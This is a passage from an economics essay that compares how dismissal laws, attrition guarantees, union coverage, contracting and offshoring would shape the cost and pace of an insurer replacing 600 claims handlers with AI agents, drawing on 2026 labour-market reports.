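Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims handlers who each earn 60,000 a year and have worked there for 12 years on average. Within a year, AI agents can do 60% of the work, at an annual cost of 12,000 for each job they replace. Replacing 600 handlers saves 48,000 a year per job, or 28.8 million a year in total.

| Rule | Cost to the insurer | Payback | When the 600 jobs are gone |
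|---|---|---|---|
| US at-will employment, with federal notice | 60 days' pay: 5.9 million | 2.5 months | After 60 days |
| German social plan | Half a month's pay per year of service: 18 million | 7.5 months | After talks and notice, perhaps nine months |
| Chinese mass redundancy (Article 41) | One month's pay per year of service: 36 million | 15 months | After consultation |
| Hangzhou reasoning | Double severance: 72 million | 2.5 years | Once the insurer pays, unless a court orders reinstatement |
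| Dismissal at the Dutch level | 2.6 years' pay: 93.6 million | 3.25 years | After the procedure |
| Attrition guarantee | About 106 million in lost savings | Not applicable | Almost nine years |
| Port-style ban on full automation | Wages of the people who approve claims | Immediate | Most could go at once |
| Law that fixes staffing at today's level | 28.8 million every year | Never | Not while the law lasts |

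Under the attrition guarantee, the insurer can only wait. If 10% of handlers leave each year and it replaces none of them, 900 remain after one year and 810 after two. The number left after t years is

1,000 × 0.9^t

which falls to 400 after about 8.7 years. Over that period the insurer pays people for some 2,200 years of work that agents could have done.

With Dutch dismissal costs and no guarantee, the insurer's cheapest plan would be to dismiss about 390 handlers immediately and let the other 210 jobs lapse as people left over four years. This would cost about 80 million, ignoring interest. Beyond those 390, dismissing another handler would cost more than waiting for one to leave. High dismissal costs would therefore protect about a third of the threatened jobs for up to four years.

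The 10% leaving rate is an assumption, and at 5% the same cut would take almost 18 years. People are less likely to quit when other jobs are scarce, so an attrition guarantee would slow automation most if many insurers brought in agents at once.

An attrition guarantee can also restrict the employer very little. Munich Re's insurance subsidiary Ergo plans to cut about 1,000 positions in Germany by the end of 2030, mainly in telephone service and claims processing, without forced redundancies, according to Claims Journal's *Munich Re Unit to Cut 1,000 Positions as AI Takes Over Jobs* (2026). *Munich Re's Ergo maps out AI-driven workforce overhaul* (Araullo, 2026) reports that the company expects about 200 people a year to leave through retirement and other ordinary departures. Ergo has around 13,000 employees in Germany, so the planned cut is only about 1.5% a year. Ergo's head of personnel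 said in Roland Berger's *"Future of HR" dialogue series* that almost a third of the insurance industry's workforce should retire by 2030. The promise would restrict Ergo much more if agents could soon do 60% of the work.

### Why the rules give such different results

The American insurer owes its handlers little beyond notice. In practice, US restructurings cost about seven months' pay per worker, which would be 21 million here. The insurer would recover that within nine months.

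In Germany, delay could cost more than severance. The insurer loses 2.4 million in savings for each month it waits, and a worker with 12 years' service is entitled to five months' notice. If a dispute with the works council added four months, the insurer would lose 21.6 million over the nine months, on top of the 18 million for the social plan. The total of 39.6 million is still less than half of what Coatanlem and Coste's German figure of 31 months' pay implies, perhaps because companies in large restructurings pay far more than the usual starting point in severance talks.

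The Hangzhou reasoning covers only individual dismissals, so the insurer might avoid it by dismissing all 600 handlers together under Article 41, at half the cost. If courts in a country that enforces reinstatement adopted the same reasoning, the insurer would have to buy the handlers out or wait for them to leave.

An insurer could satisfy a ban like the East Coast dockers' by having someone approve each claim with a click. If handling a claim takes an hour and checking an agent's decision takes ten minutes, one person could approve the work of six, so 100 of the 600 jobs would remain.

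The dockers' other rule, one operator for each new yard crane, is hard to apply to software. An insurer could run a single agent on 10,000 claims or 10,000 copies on one claim each, so the contract would have to tie staffing to the number of claims. The dockers' penalty for breaking the technology rules comes to $3.65 million over a year, which this insurer could pay out of less than two months' savings.

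If a law fixed the number of handlers per claim and the insurer had two million policyholders, the lost savings would cost each of them 14.40 a year, too little for most to notice. The law would have to cover every policy sold in the country, wherever the insurer handled the claims. No insurance law now does this, and it would be harder to defend than nurse staffing ratios, because few customers feel safer when more people process their claims.

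### Not hiring

Every rule in the table except fixed staffing lets the insurer stop recruiting. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The estimate comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report by the non-profit RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market. The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

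AI can't explain the whole gap. Employers also hired heavily during the pandemic and later faced higher interest rates, as the researchers acknowledge. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in these industries peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI therefore could not have caused the first part of the decline. But the same industries have continued to produce more with fewer people, as we would expect if technology were replacing some of them.

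The size of the gap also depends on the trend. *Missing Workers and Missing Jobs Since the Pandemic* argued that the estimate of an earlier shortfall, at more than five million jobs, was too high because it assumed that employment would keep growing as fast as it had while unemployment was falling. That growth could not continue indefinitely. A trend based on 2005 to 2019 has less of this problem because it includes a deep recession, but the choice of years still affects the size of the gap.

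Evidence about young people is more direct. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying industries. But in a survey of nearly 1,500 executives, reported in the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), 46% of those whose companies had at least explored AI said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025, and 13% said they had reduced it. Both findings could be right, since the survey counts companies rather than jobs, and a few large employers can cut more jobs than many small ones add.

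### Contractors and offshoring

If 300 of the 600 handlers worked for a contractor, the insurer could end its contract with that company first and owe those handlers nothing. At the Dutch level, the insurer's dismissal cost would fall from 93.6 million to 46.8 million. The contractor might owe its own staff severance, but perhaps much less if they were on short contracts.

There is no good count of the people in this position. A US government survey in July 2023 found 11.9 million independent contractors, or 7.4% of workers, but that figure leaves out permanent employees of outsourcing firms, who are the most likely to process claims for an insurer.

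Call centres give a better idea of the scale. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year for eight straight quarters, and the decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call centres grew in line with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then fell behind.

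The industry is still growing in the Philippines. Its contact centres and business-process firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, quotes an economist who believes AI is "fueling its expansion". The Philippines could be gaining work from richer countries while the worldwide total shrinks. The Philippine figure also includes back-office work.

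Offshoring therefore remains a realistic way to avoid a rule against AI. If a contract banned AI agents but allowed outsourcing, an insurer could send its claims to a contractor in Manila that uses them. A bipartisan US bill, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would discourage companies from moving calls abroad, but it would have little effect on claims that an AI agent settles in the US.

A decline of 5.3% over more than two years is also slow for one of the occupations most exposed to AI. The decline may speed up, since the latest quarter had the steepest fall so far and the call-centre company TaskUs expects agents to cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. But employers have not yet replaced call-centre workers nearly as fast as the insurer in the example replaces its handlers.

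### New firms and new labels

A start-up can avoid dismissal costs by never hiring the handlers. But as Canton notes, existing medium-sized and large firms account for most employment and output. He expects countries with strict dismissal laws to develop a small group of advanced firms and a large group that lags behind. Jobs would then move to the new firms gradually, as customers switched to them.

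A new insurer needs capital and a licence, but a firm that only handles claims for insurers needs much less. Such a firm could do the work of the 600 handlers for 7.2 million a year in agent costs, compared with 36 million in wages. If it charged the insurer 20 million, both would gain. EU law sometimes requires a firm that takes over an activity to take on the staff as well. But for work that depends mainly on people, this rule often doesn't apply if the new firm takes over neither major assets nor most of the workforce, and a firm that relies on software has good reason to take neither.

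An employer can also attribute its layoffs to something other than AI, though some insurers do name it. The head of Allianz's travel insurance division said the division would cut up to 1,800 jobs because of AI, according to Reuters' *Allianz to cut up to 1,800 jobs due to increasing AI use* (2026). Claims Journal reports that the Dutch bank ING put nearly 1,000 jobs at risk and cited "digitalization, AI, and evolving customer needs". From that explanation, nobody outside the bank could work out which jobs were lost to AI.

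American insurers have cut more jobs since early 2025 than they did in the financial crisis, according to *US insurers have slashed jobs. Should Australia worry?* (Sellers, 2026). In *Are insurers cutting jobs before AI proves its value?*, Snape (2026) asks whether the technology insurers are funding with the savings has delivered the expected results. If an insurer dismisses 50 people to pay for AI that doesn't work yet, a clause that covers only jobs AI has taken over would not protect them, because AI caused the layoffs without taking over their work.

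### Who has a union contract to begin with

Contracts can't restrain AI agents where there are no contracts. The share of employees that union agreements cover varies enormously:

| Country | Approximate share of employees covered |
|---|---|
| Italy and France | Nearly all |
| Sweden | Almost 90% |
| Spain | 80% or more |
| Germany | 50% |
| Canada | 30% |
| Japan | 17% |
| United States | 11% |

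Contract coverage is lower still in many of the American offices where agents could do most of the work. It is roughly 2% in US finance and insurance, compared with roughly 70% in the same sector in Germany. Among US office and administrative workers it is around 10%, but that group includes postal workers and many public employees, who are much more likely to have a union.

French and Italian agreements mostly set minimum pay and conditions for an industry, and an insurer can follow them while replacing its staff. High coverage therefore doesn't guarantee strong limits on AI, but it means that unions and employers could reach every insurer at once by adding an AI clause to an existing agreement. American unions would first have to organise insurers' offices.

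### What the data on European firms can show

If AI had already cut employment in Europe, it might be possible to see whether strict rules had reduced the losses, but Aldasoro and colleagues found no such cut in data from 2019 to 2024. Firms with good managers are more likely both to use AI and to grow, so a simple comparison would make AI's effect on jobs look better than it is. To avoid this, Aldasoro and colleagues matched each EU firm with five similar American firms and counted it as an AI user if most of those five were.

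On this measure, AI raised output per worker by about 4% and average pay by about 3%. Employment was 1.2% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 3% to a rise of about 1%, which makes large average job losses in these firms unlikely.

It could still miss a cut like the one in the example. If the insurer had 20,000 employees, losing 600 handlers would reduce its staff by 3%. The study also excludes banks and insurers, and it counts a firm as using AI even if only part of the business uses older tools such as data analytics. Using American firms as a stand-in could also hide effects, since a European firm may not use AI even if its American counterparts do. The employment figures reflect posts that firms did not refill, but not jobs lost at their contractors or competitors.

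In a footnote, Aldasoro and colleagues add that the effect on employment did not vary with the strictness of a country's dismissal law. This could mean that the law makes no difference or, equally, that there were too few AI-related job losses for it to prevent.

### Losing jobs to rivals

Protection can destroy more jobs than it saves if it makes an employer uncompetitive. Suppose the insurer collects a billion a year in premiums. If it has to keep all its handlers, a rival that uses agents can charge almost 3% less. Many people compare prices when buying insurance, so the insurer could lose enough business to endanger the other 400 handlers, and sales and technical staff whom agents could not have replaced. India's state-owned banks similarly fell behind once private banks could open with computers from the start.

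This argument is much weaker against a national rule that binds the insurer's competitors too. The disadvantage from an attrition guarantee also shrinks each year as more handlers leave.

National rules can't protect workers whose customers are abroad. If the Philippines made its call centres keep their staff, American companies could cancel their contracts and use AI agents themselves.

### Buying time

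The case for slowing the change depends on how long people need to find other work. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may need to change jobs over the next decade. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate, which can take months or years to earn.

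An attrition guarantee would cost the insurer in the example about 106 million, but it would cost society much less. Suppose a dismissed handler would spend a year out of work and then find a job in which she produced 50,000 a year. Keeping her in the old job for that first year loses no output and saves the 12,000 an agent would cost. Each year after that costs society 38,000, because she could be producing 50,000 elsewhere while an agent did her old work for 12,000.

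On these figures, a delay is worthwhile for about as long as the handler would otherwise be unemployed. A delay of a year or two is easy to justify, and so is a longer one if hundreds of people would be competing for the same vacancies, which is the crowding Levy Yeyati describes. Beraja and Zorzi's argument about workers who can't borrow also supports a temporary delay. A delay of almost nine years is much harder to justify unless other work is very scarce.

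Slowing job cuts helps workers only if they can use the time to prepare for a better job. Ergo's agreement with its union includes a reskilling academy that teaches digital and language skills, according to Coverager's *ERGO and union agree to job protection framework through 2030*. Revelio Labs found that half of the former call-centre workers who changed jobs in middle-income countries went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. AI agents may take over many of those jobs next. Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on the economy, wants governments to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services, Irwin and Brown report. That would give displaced handlers other jobs to move into, which slowing the cuts alone does not.

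Delaying job cuts also hurts people looking for their first job. If the insurer dismissed 600 handlers at once, it would still hire about 40 people a year to replace those leaving the remaining 400 jobs. Under the attrition guarantee, it would hire nobody for almost nine years, eliminating about 350 of those openings. Phasing the cut over three years would eliminate about 120.
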